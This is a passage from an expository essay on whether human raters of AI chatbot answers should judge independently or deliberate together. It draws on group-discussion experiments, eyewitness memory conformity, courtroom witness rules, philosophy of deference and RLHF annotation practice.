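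Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in groups without the chatbot and from 48.9% to 57.4% in groups with it. Guessing would give 33%. The chatbot increased the share of articles on which a group agreed from 85% to 95% but did not significantly improve accuracy. The models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, are obsolete, and finding a machine-written paragraph is a different task from judging whether an answer is good.

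Everyone in the deepfake experiment judged the same articles twice, and no group did so without discussion. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore come from the second look, but nobody can say how much. People can improve just by revising. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators who went back over their answers became more accurate, and their agreement rose on all three tasks (on one of them, from an alpha of 0.685 to 0.731). But in Becker and colleagues' experiment, people who revised numerical estimates on their own hardly improved.

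Mid-project meetings are hard to assess for a similar reason. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students labelled citizens' contributions to public consultations. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficult cases. Their median accuracy at classifying passages then rose from 63% to 77%, though the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. The researchers credit the meeting with greatly improving quality, but the students also had more practice by then.

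### Disagreements that discussion cannot settle

Raters sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. In 2018, Mike Schaekermann and colleagues studied this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, using one task with objective answers and one that was more subjective. Whether crowd workers could settle a case by discussing it depended on how much they disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and the amount and quality of their discussion.

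Discussion often can't improve ratings because information is missing. If a parent hasn't given the child's weight, five raters can't find it out by talking to one another. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, cite earlier work in which discussion failed because the context was ambiguous or missing. They therefore distinguish ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure of their own judgement, from disagreement, where raters are sure but give different ratings.

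Their procedure starts with an annotation tool that measures both ambiguity and disagreement. Highly ambiguous items get extra context, such as the post a comment replied to. Items that cause a lot of disagreement go to a new group of raters, who judge them, discuss them and write guidelines.

Chen and Zhang tested this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% on the word task and 25.7% on the toxicity task. For the tenth of items with the most disagreement, guidelines from the discussions reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. But giving context for every item raised disagreement slightly, by 2.1% and 3.5%.

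In a simulation, matching the remedy to the item reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the items that received a remedy, but the reduction across all items was not statistically significant. These figures also measure raters' uncertainty, not their accuracy. Still, telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart is useful to an organiser with a limited budget, because it can prevent a long meeting about an answer that nobody has enough information to judge.

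Discussion can also fail to reveal a gap in the guidelines. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussion. They still agreed too little for their labels to be reliable for training a classifier. The researchers concluded afterwards that the guidelines should have stated whether to label implicit evaluations, explicit ones or both, a rule the semester of discussion had not produced.

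### Several small groups instead of one large one

Dividing raters into small groups that have no contact with each other can let them talk without one mistake spreading to everyone. In 2018, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues tested this with a live crowd of 5,180 people, who answered general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original answers, and so was the average of just four groups' answers.

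The drug example shows why this arrangement can work. Suppose there are 25 raters and, as before, each has a 20% chance of knowing about a real interaction and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless combination. Suppose also that one objector, right or wrong, always persuades everyone in the same discussion.

| Arrangement of 25 raters | Real interactions caught | Safe answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
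| All isolated, majority vote | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One meeting of 25 | 99.6% | 72% |
| Five groups of five, majority of the groups | 80% | 8% |

One large meeting catches nearly every real problem but also accepts nearly every false alarm. With five separate groups, a false alarm changes the result only if it arises independently in three of them. Real groups accept fewer false alarms than this and also ignore good objections, so the percentages are only illustrative.

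In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) repeated the procedure with AI models. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered separately, then tried to reach consensus in a chat of up to ten rounds. In most tasks, they then answered alone again. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, judge conference papers, look for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

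On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the same three models' first answers. For the jar, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. The consensus was also more accurate than the estimates the models gave after seeing one another's numbers without discussing them. This supports the idea that exchanging reasons improves accuracy more than exchanging scores alone. By contrast, the ratings of the AI conference reviewers described earlier moved closer together without moving closer to human ratings.

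Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either task where the researchers tried them. The best single model beat groups of different models on three of the four tasks, but which model was best varied by task, so an organiser could not have known which one to trust.

The experiment can't show that human raters would benefit in the same way. The models had no jobs or working relationships to protect. They all received the same material, so none had private evidence to leave out. They also almost always agreed in the end, reaching consensus in 1,241 of 1,244 groups. The result for copies has no exact human equivalent, although five raters from the same training course may have less to teach one another than an organiser expects.

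### Rules that only one group knows

A group that discusses many items develops its own rules for difficult cases. This raises agreement inside the group, but another group may settle on different rules. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the way courts in different countries build different bodies of law from precedent.

Six pairs of researchers rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All the pairs started with the same one-sentence definitions. The two members of each pair rated 50 replies separately, calculated their agreement and met for 30 minutes to discuss their differences. They repeated this for several rounds and then wrote guidelines. The target for agreement was an average kappa of 0.7. Two pairs had to rate the same 50 replies again until they reached the target, and both succeeded.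 The other four pairs moved on to new replies after each meeting, and none reached it.

Agreement dropped when the two successful pairs started a new set of replies, so some of their success was specific to the replies they had discussed. The pairs also adopted different rules. One judged information content by how specific a reply was, while another considered its length and whether it was factually correct. Two pairs ignored the user's prompt when judging humanlikeness, so a reply that just repeated the prompt could get a high score. Two others marked such replies down.

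Crowd workers who had never met the researchers then rated 400 replies using the written guidelines. For the four pairs that had moved on to new replies each time, the average kappas were:

| | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Agreement fell least on appropriateness, probably because all of the pairs had independently defined it as whether a reply made sense in context. With the other two pairs' guidelines, workers using different sets agreed less on humanlikeness than workers using the same set, but their kappa on information content (0.13) was between the values for the two sets used alone (0.09 and 0.20).

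Every pair talked while writing its guidelines, so the experiment can't show how much the rules would have differed without discussion. But it does show that high agreement within a group is weak evidence that an outsider would give the same ratings. If one panel requires a "safe" answer to state the daily maximum, another doesn't, and each rates a different chatbot, the organiser may mistake a difference in the panels' rules for a difference between the chatbots.

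A newcomer can expose rules that a group has stopped noticing. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a team settled disagreements through several rounds of discussion and revised its guidelines as it went. A new annotator who later joined two returning ones found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of them was barely above chance. The returning annotators may have absorbed rules that the guidelines didn't state, or the newcomer may have been stricter.

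Discussion can still be worthwhile when it changes the rules, provided the organiser knows that is its purpose. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, worked with six annotators who labelled social media posts for hostility towards autistic people. After each round, they discussed the sentences they had disagreed on. Rizvi reports that working together improved the annotators' understanding of one another's perspectives. It also revealed that they disagreed because some looked for slurs, some tried to work out who was speaking, and some considered the harm a sentence might do. More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context.

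Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. But the labels also changed between rounds, and the annotators eventually chose a simple yes-or-no scheme, so the improvement can't be credited to better understanding alone. Working as a group also removed distinctions that individuals had made. In the third round, half of the annotators had labelled some sentences ableist but not specifically anti-autistic, and in the group session they labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also became less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others.

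### When to expect a gain

Discussion is most promising when raters can check each other's claims. The large gains in *Cicero* came from questions with written rules or one demonstrably best answer. Raters can also look up a drug interaction, but they have no handbook for deciding whether a reply sounds warm. On a question like that, discussion may produce only a shared convention.

Raters also need to have something to teach each other. In the chess experiment, groups whose members differed more in the quality of their first answers tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.295). Differences in which moves they chose had no such relationship with improvement (0.076). Five people who disagree because they are all guessing won't gain much from a meeting, but a pharmacist, a nurse and a parent might, especially if the organiser asks each of them what they checked before letting the group look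 for a consensus.

For discussion to help, the person with the decisive fact must also be able to persuade the others. Zhu and colleagues looked at players who initially disagreed with the most talkative member of their group. These players were more likely to switch to that member's move when it was the best one and when the member gave more reasons. How much of the talking the member did had no clear effect. This is encouraging, but the players were strangers solving puzzles in an online chat. The rater who described bullying in consensus meetings worked for a company that was laying people off, and a junior rater there might give way to a supervisor even with the right handbook open.

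Finally, raters should record their own verdicts before they talk. This gives each of them a considered view to defend and preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether a language model had corrected an error, and the researchers published the kappa of 0.68 from before the two reconciled their labels. They reasoned that this figure measured the reliability of the scoring rubric, while a later one would have measured the consensus. First answers also show when a group passes over a member's better answer. Zhu and colleagues needed them to discover that 60 discussions ended with the group favouring a worse move than one of its members had already found.

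## How evaluating differs from giving testimony

Courts have long kept witnesses apart. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree, which discredits their story. Only some of the reasons for separating witnesses apply to raters, because other people can usually examine what a rater judges.

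### Keeping witnesses out of the courtroom

US federal courts follow Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If either side asks, the judge must send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot hear one another testify. The judge may also do this without a request. Four kinds of people can stay:

- a party to the case who is an individual
- one officer or employee who represents a party that is an organisation
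- anyone whose presence a party shows to be essential to its case
- anyone whom a statute allows to attend

Crime victims fall under the last exception. According to the evidence treatise *§ 19.09 Key Points*, federal laws from the 1990s let victims who are also witnesses attend unless hearing the other testimony would materially affect their own. Some states give judges more discretion. Minnesota judges may refuse to exclude witnesses, although the committee comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 615. Exclusion of Witnesses* says they should rarely refuse in criminal cases.

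Until 2023 the federal rule mentioned only the courtroom, and courts disagreed about whether it also stopped an excluded witness from reading the transcript. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) let judges forbid people from telling excluded witnesses about the testimony and forbid those witnesses from looking for it. The committee note describes the rule's core purpose as preventing witnesses from tailoring their testimony to the evidence at trial, which they can do as easily from a transcript as from the courtroom. Raters who work in separate rooms but share a spreadsheet can likewise tailor their ratings to one another's.

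Rule 615 covers what witnesses learn from the trial. Before the trial, they may have been talking to each other for months, and research suggests that even honest witnesses pick up details from one another in such conversations.

### What happens when witnesses talk

In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people a video of a crime. Both members of each pair believed they had seen the same video, but the researchers had filmed the crime from two angles, so each person saw details that the other could not. Some pairs discussed the crime and others did not. Everyone then took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the crime, 71% reported at least one detail that only their partner had seen.

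The partners were not lying, since the details were in the other video. But after the conversation, both reported something only one of them had seen, so a detective who treated the second report as corroboration would count the same observation twice.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. In *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion* (2019), Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues tested 486 people in ten countries and found the effect in all ten samples. People were especially likely to repeat a partner's wrong detail if they had not disputed it during the conversation. In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (2024), Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues found the same pattern among 36 pairs who talked by video call from home. These results don't prove that objecting protects a witness, because people who object may have better memories.

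*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes how witnesses to the 2003 murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh waited together in a small room and discussed what they had seen. One mentioned a camouflage military jacket, and several others then described it to the police, who put it in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed that the killer had worn a grey hooded sweatshirt.

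*When Eyewitnesses Talk* (Wright, Memon and colleagues, 2009) gives three reasons why a witness might repeat someone else's mistake. Two also apply to raters, who may want to avoid the awkwardness of disagreeing or may trust others who seem to know better. The third is memory distortion, in which a person comes to remember seeing something they only heard about. In one experiment that Gabbert and colleagues review, people tried to mark the details in their own reports that they had heard from a partner, but wrongly attributed about half of them to the pictures they had seen. In another, people questioned a week after the discussion correctly identified the source of such details only 43% of the time.

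Warning witnesses that a partner may have misled them does not reliably stop them from repeating false details. In one study, 28% of people warned a week after the discussion still repeated at least one, compared with 32% of those who received no warning. In another study, a more explicit warning on the same day as the discussion worked much better but did not eliminate the problem. Gabbert and colleagues therefore advise police to separate witnesses and, where possible, to record what each remembers before they talk.

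Conversation between witnesses can also remove errors. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second film clip and interviewed everyone alone. They then interviewed some pairs separately again and the rest together, with or without advice on how to help each other remember. Over the two rounds, pairs interviewed separately made an average of 14.7 errors, compared with 12.0 for pairs interviewed together without advice and 11.4 for those given advice. The number of correct details did not differ significantly. The benefit was modest, and the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant after a third round in which everyone was interviewed alone. Vredeveldt and van Koppen recommend interviewing witnesses separately first and then together.

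These pairs had watched the same clip, so each person had some chance of recognising the other's mistakes. In the 2003 experiment, each person had seen a different video and could not check their partner's extra details. Raters who judge the same answer are more like the pairs who saw the same clip, and they can also look at the answer again.

### Which reasons apply to raters

A court without a recording of a crime depends on what witnesses remember, whereas raters can usually still see the item they are judging. If two raters disagree about whether the chatbot gave a daily maximum, they can scroll up and check.

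This also changes how much depends on the rater's word. When a witness says the killer wore a camouflage jacket, the statement itself is the evidence. When the pharmacist marks an answer unsafe because ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, the evidence is in the answer and the handbook, so anyone who has both can check the verdict without trusting the pharmacist.

But organisers often don't check raters' judgements. They hire raters because they cannot read thousands of answers themselves, and many collect verdicts without reasons. An organiser who counts five such verdicts relies on the raters' word much as a court relies on a witness's, and has the same need to avoid counting one opinion five times.

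Memory is less of a problem for raters than for witnesses, though raters may still have trouble remembering what they thought before a discussion. If witnesses often forget which details came from someone else, raters may also forget which objections came from a colleague. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested memories of events rather than opinions. But it suggests that asking raters afterwards whether a discussion influenced them is a poor substitute for recording their verdicts before it.

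Raters may still collude, though usually for different reasons than witnesses. A witness may want to protect a friend or win money. A rater seldom cares which chatbot wins, but may want to finish quickly and look reliable, and agreeing on verdicts in advance achieves both. Telling raters that their work matters may not help. Wright and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people picked a culprit from a line-up after hearing an accomplice of the researchers choose the wrong person. People who believed that police and courts would use the results conformed less when the task was easy but more when it was hard, apparently because they wanted to be right and did not trust their memories.

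A rater who gives reasons for a verdict is closer to an expert witness, who assesses evidence, than to an eyewitness, who saw what happened. Courts treat the two differently. Under Rule 702, an expert may give an opinion if the side that calls the expert shows that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The other side can challenge each of these points. Experts can also qualify as essential under Rule 615 and stay to hear other witnesses, because lawyers often need their own expert's advice while they cross-examine the opposing one.

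Jurors are another useful comparison because they judge evidence they have all heard and then discuss it. Judges usually tell them not to research the case, and not to talk about it even with each other until deliberations begin. Under Rule 606(b) of the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), when a court reviews a verdict, jurors generally cannot testify about what they said to one another, but they can testify that outside information or pressure reached them.

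| | Witness | Juror | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for what they say** | Memory of an event | Evidence presented in court | An item they can usually reopen |
| **Can others check it?** | Often only indirectly | Yes, the other jurors heard the same evidence | Usually, if the rater gives reasons |
| **Contact with others in the role** | Restricted during the trial | Required once they have heard the evidence | The organiser decides |
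| **Main danger** | One account passes for several | Outside information or pressure | One opinion passes for several, or an outside cue reaches everyone |

A panel of raters could work like a jury, reading the answer and the handbook and then reaching a verdict together without seeing an AI judge's suggestion. This is a reasonable way to make one decision, but a unanimous verdict from twelve jurors is not the same as twelve independent opinions. An organiser also needs to know how the votes stood at the start, and the secrecy that protects jurors would hide this.

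### How much a follower's agreement adds

Suppose the pharmacist marks an answer unsafe and four other raters defer. The organiser has five votes, but it isn't obvious how many reasons there are to believe the verdict. Philosophers have debated a similar question about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion.

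Goldman compares how likely a follower is to agree with the leader when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the follower's agreement is not evidence for the leader's view.

Suppose two raters evaluate an answer that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The first, who is right 70% of the time, marks it safe. The second might work in any of four ways. The third way is to look for mistakes in the first verdict, and a rater who does this rejects 40% of wrong verdicts and 5% of correct ones.

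| What the second rater does | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance the answer is safe if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every verdict | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Copies half at random and judges the rest alone | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Accepts the verdict unless they find a mistake | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Judges every item alone | 70% | 30% | 84% |

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied to this kind of argument in a 2013 essay on disagreement. She argued that people can depend on a source without following it blindly. They may have considered whether the source is reliable and stayed alert to reasons for doubt. If so, their agreement is still some evidence. The third rater in the table is an example.

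Disagreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a checker who has seen the first rater's verdict than from a rater who worked alone. If the checker rejects the first rater's "safe", the chance that the answer is safe drops from 70% to 23%. If an equally accurate rater who had worked alone disagreed, it would drop only to 50%. Having a second person check a verdict can therefore be useful, but mainly when they object.

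Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that the principle behind the guru argument is true in general, and says that Goldman's formal case for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could matter, for example, if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. If four raters have each seen the pharmacist get difficult cases right, their deference is evidence that the pharmacist is competent, even if none of them knows anything about warfarin.

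This helps an organiser only a little, because they can usually look up the pharmacist's record directly. The harder problem is that a second "safe" looks the same in the data whichever of the four methods produced it. A rater who defers should therefore say so, so that the organiser can decide how much weight to give the extra vote.

### Taking someone's word about morality or taste

Taking a pharmacist's word about a drug interaction is sensible, but many philosophers find it stranger to take someone's word that a joke is cruel or that a poem is beautiful. In *Art and Its Objects*, Richard Wollheim held that aesthetic judgements must rest on first-hand experience, and that people can hardly ever pass them on. On this view, someone who has only read the reviews can say that a film is supposed to be moving, but not that it is moving.

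Alison Hills made a related argument about morality in 2009. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so may be right, and may even know that it is wrong, but does not understand why. They cannot explain the judgment or work out what it implies for a new case.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. He argued that if a friend is more likely than you to judge correctly, ignoring the friend's advice increases the risk that you will wrong somebody, and your wish to think for yourself does not justify putting others at greater risk.

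Suppose raters must decide whether a chatbot's message to a grieving widow is insensitive. A rater who defers to a hospice nurse may well give the right label. But if Hills is right, that rater will be no better at judging the next message and cannot give the organiser a reason that anyone else could check.

Enoch's argument seems to apply better to the organiser than to the raters, because the organiser decides whether to release the chatbot and so risks hurting widows. An organiser who thinks the nurse is the best judge can give the nurse's verdict more weight, but needs everyone's own opinion to do this properly. A rater can reasonably believe that the nurse is right and still submit their own first impression, as long as the organiser knows that is what the rating records.

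### When raters really are witnesses

Some rating tasks require information only the rater can report. If the question is "Did this message offend you?", the rater's answer is the evidence, and nobody can check it by rereading the message. A colleague who says "No, it isn't offensive" is judging the message, which doesn't show whether it offended the rater.

After a discussion, a rater who was offended by a chatbot's message may hide their reaction, or may sincerely feel differently. But even a sincere rater is then reporting a reaction formed after hearing a colleague defend the message, and most users will read it without hearing any defence. An organiser who wants to know how users will react should therefore collect the reports before the raters talk.

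The other case is a live session that nobody recorded. Suppose five raters each talk to a voice assistant about a sick child for twenty minutes, then fill in a form. One remembers that the assistant interrupted, and another remembers that it recommended a dose without asking the child's weight. They can't replay the conversations, so they are eyewitnesses in the ordinary sense.

The raters are also in a similar position to the pairs who watched different videos. A chatbot can respond differently each time, so each rater took part in a different conversation. If they talk before filling in their forms, a dangerous dose that the chatbot recommended once may appear in three reports, and the organiser might conclude that the fault is common. Recording the sessions would solve most of this problem and let other people check the reports. If privacy rules forbid recording, each rater should write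 an account alone, immediately after the session.

### What the organiser wants from raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers use human preferences to train a model.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers and try to give the verdicts the designers would give if they had time. Designers who disagree with a rating can overrule it. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels.

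In the second role, raters provide evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. Raters who give evidence about facts need relevant knowledge, while those who give evidence about what a community believes or prefers need to be representative of that community or good at detecting its views. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this second role because its researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

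In the third role, raters have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, not because they have found the correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and says that they must be a random or representative sample of the public. The designers probably also have to consent to this authority, which they seldom do explicitly. Five freelancers do not have authority in this sense if a company can overrule them at will.

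Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing raters, instructing them, checking their work and combining their ratings. For example, he thinks agreement between raters is a suitable check when they are applying the designers' standard or judging facts, but not when they represent a varied public, because their disagreement may be part of what the designers need to know. He also criticises Anthropic's researchers for discussing hard cases with raters in an ongoing chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgements with the raters' own.

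That criticism is about influence from designers. Coyne does not say whether raters should be isolated from one another, so the last column of this table is inferred from his account of the roles.

| Role | Coyne's example of a suitable question | Contact between raters (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Useful if it spreads the designers' answers, harmful if it spreads a rater's guess |
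| Evidence about facts | Is the model's judgement about a medication dose correct? | Separate verdicts first, then discussion |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | None before raters report their reactions |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Open debate, then a private vote |

In extension, the designers decide what counts as correct, so raters lose nothing by learning what the designers think. But if one rater misunderstands the guidelines and explains them to four others, all five will make the same mistake. Questions should go to the designers, who can send the answer to everyone. Separate ratings still help test the guidelines, since raters who have conferred may agree even if the written instructions are unclear.

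When raters provide evidence about facts, having them record their verdicts separately first stops one rater's error from spreading to the others. If a pharmacist among them gives a warning, the others can check it in a later discussion instead of taking it on trust.

For evidence about preferences, the right procedure depends on how the question is worded. If raters report their own reactions, discussion may change the reactions that the organiser wants to measure. If they predict whether most people in their town would be offended, they are estimating a fact about other people, and someone who knows the town better could help the rest. Even then, the organiser should collect each rater's prediction before any discussion.

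Authority is the weakest reason for isolating raters from each other. Legislators and jurors debate before they vote, and a decision can be more legitimate if the losing side has been heard. Coyne considers independence from the designers essential to authority. Designers undermine that independence if they choose raters because they agree with them, train them with worked examples or override them when they deviate. Raters also need protection from domineering colleagues, and a private vote after the debate would provide some.

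Many real instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by company policy, the community's standards or their own. He recommends dividing such tasks into separate questions and designing a process for each. An organiser could then set different rules for contact between raters on each question, even when the questions concern the same answer. For example, pharmacists could separately judge the dose in a chatbot's answer and then compare their reasons, while parents reported, without hearing one another, whether the chatbot had talked down to them.

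## How isolation is carried out, and when raters may talk

An organiser who wants independent verdicts has to keep raters from influencing one another at every stage, from the first training session to the final label. Suppose the five raters are scoring 200 answers about children's medicines, half from one chatbot and half from another. They could influence one another during training, through the software, in a group chat, or in a meeting about the answers they disagree on, and each of these routes needs a different control.

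### Controls from training to the final label

Raters can talk freely during training, as long as they practise on items that won't count towards the results. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of AI advice to Rwandan community health workers, assigns 12 general practitioners to four panels of three. The doctors first train on 10 simulated cases so that they all use the scoring rubric the same way. Each doctor then reviews the real consultations alone.

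Practising together catches misunderstandings early. If one rater thinks 5 means the most dangerous answers, a colleague will probably notice within an hour. But if the trainer forgets about daily maximums, all five raters may forget them too.

An organiser can check whether training has worked by giving raters new items to judge alone after the discussion. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a survey of how researchers describe their human evaluations. Three contributors each coded 10 papers alone, discussed their answers one-to-one with the lead authors, and then coded five new papers alone. They reached 73% agreement before starting on their share of the survey. Agreement on the original 10 papers would have been much less informative, because the contributors could have remembered what the lead authors told them.

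Another control is to have software assign items to raters at random, so that the harshest raters don't all judge the same chatbot. A large pool of raters also helps, because two people who judge the same item are unlikely to know each other. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 crowd workers, with three judging each pair of AI-generated interfaces. But all of them were native English speakers in the United States who had degrees and regularly used chatbots, so they may have shared some tastes.

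Software should also shuffle the order of the answers. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written replies with real ones from a question-and-answer site, and the researchers randomised the order "at the item level". Randomising by item balances the two positions across the whole dataset, but raters who judge the same pair can still share a bias towards one position unless the order is shuffled separately for each rater.

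Organisers should also hide which model wrote each answer, although raters may still guess. The researchers didn't tell the students which answer came from an AI, but they asked them which one looked more human and, on the same page, which one they would rather endorse. The researchers told them to treat the questions separately, but someone who has just decided that an answer is artificial may find that hard to ignore. Asking for the preference first, on its own page, would have been safer.

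An answer's style can influence a judge who doesn't know who wrote it. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians and AI judges graded replies to patients without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4 still favoured replies from a tool built on GPT-4 over those drafted by clinicians. The researchers suspect it recognised its own style, but judges from two other model families favoured the same tool, so the AI judges may just like the way language models write.

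Organisers should also hide experimental conditions from raters. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the researchers altered a language model's internal processing to see whether it would stop repeating a falsehood. They shuffled its answers together with answers from a control condition, so neither of the two raters knew which answers the researchers hoped to see improve.

While rating is under way, each rater needs a separate account or spreadsheet that shows nobody else's scores. This prevents anchoring and copying on screen, but raters can still share scores by phone. A rule against discussing items still being rated fills that gap if raters obey it. Organisers can make the rule easier to obey by giving each rater the items in a different order, so that two colleagues at lunch will seldom have just judged the same answer. If two raters then often submit labels for the same item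 within a minute of each other, the organiser has a reason to ask why. Researchers didn't have this clue when students labelled Setswana tweets, because the students worked in matching batches.

When a rater submits a score, the software should lock it, record the time and put any later change in a new column, so that nobody can overwrite a first opinion after a meeting. Locking doesn't show whether raters talked beforehand. It also preserves accidental clicks, so raters need a way to flag an error without deleting the original score.

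Some disagreements will remain, and a common way to settle them is to have another reviewer decide. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a multilingual model from the AI company Cohere, reports that at least two reviewers inspected every template for turning older datasets into training questions, and a third broke ties.

An adjudicator who breaks ties between two reviewers helps only by adding an independent opinion. If all three people are right 70% of the time and judge independently, the result is right 78% of the time. If the adjudicator always sides with the first reviewer, the result is right 70% of the time, which is no better than using the first reviewer alone. Adjudicators should therefore record their own verdict before they see the votes, and they should also check some items on which the reviewers agreed.

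### Questions in the group chat

Once rating starts, raters will meet cases that the guidelines don't cover. Several AI developers have handled these in group chats. Coyne quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which says that researchers answered labellers' questions about edge cases "in a shared chat room". Anthropic's researchers invited selected crowd workers to a channel on the messaging service Slack. According to their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they did this to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems, and an appendix mentions discussion of hard edge cases. Cohere's annotators for Aya also took ambiguous cases to Slack.

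Raters at Anthropic and Cohere usually had no one else's verdict on an item to copy, because each Anthropic worker chose between replies in their own conversation with the model, and Cohere gave each example to one person. These channels were therefore unlike the consensus meetings that Gemini's raters described, but a rule could still spread through them. If someone on a channel decides that an answer needs no daily maximum, everyone there may apply that decision to hundreds of later answers. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, so a single ruling could have affected most of the dataset.

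Coyne treats the mixing of researchers' and workers' judgements on Anthropic's channel as a minor case of "self-defeat", in which one part of a process undermines the purpose of another. But he concedes the channel may have been operationally necessary.

There is a good case that the channel where workers could talk with researchers was worthwhile. Workers used it to report that one type of model was slower to use, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. The researchers' opinions don't seem to have replaced the workers' own. On a sample of 320 comparisons, workers and researchers chose the same reply only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, the paper doesn't compare workers on the channel with workers outside it, so nobody can tell how much the discussions changed.

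Using one rater per item also hides disagreement. Üstün and colleagues checked for this by collecting repeat ratings of 100 prompts in each of five languages. Ratings from the two rounds agreed 67.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.38. In French, Aya beat a rival model on 72% of the prompts in one round and 58% in the other.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, had a slower process for handling raters' questions. Its 70 full-time crowd workers gave their questions to the labelling company, which discussed them with the researchers almost every day for about two months. It was hard to reach agreement on what made an answer harmless, and the researchers traced this to criteria that were too simple. Raters who never ask questions may each work around such a flaw differently.

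Sending questions to the organiser privately is safer, because a rater who asks a group "Surely this one is unsafe?" reveals their own rating to colleagues. The organiser can then send everyone a general rule with an invented example. Dating each rule makes it possible to compare ratings from before and after it, and to recheck earlier items whose ratings it would have changed.

### What published papers disclose

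Readers often can't tell which controls an evaluation used. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers, published at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, that used people to evaluate longer AI-written text. They counted a detail as reported if the paper mentioned it at all. Even so, 23% of the papers didn't give the number of annotators, and only around half included the guidelines. Among papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported how often the annotators agreed.

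Among papers that reported the number of annotators, the median was three. In a panel of three, one rater who copies another can decide the result, because two matching votes form a majority.

About 30% of the papers explained how they dealt with disagreements. Of those, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had a consensus process. So only about one paper in 20 reported a consensus process. The real proportion could be higher, since most of the papers didn't mention disagreements, and researchers may not know about informal conversations between raters.

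### Procedures that combine isolation with discussion

Some procedures let people learn from one another without losing their separate opinions. The best known is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. Each expert answers a questionnaire without meeting the others, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons behind them. The experts then answer again, and this repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are finished. The result is usually the median or average of the last round's answers.

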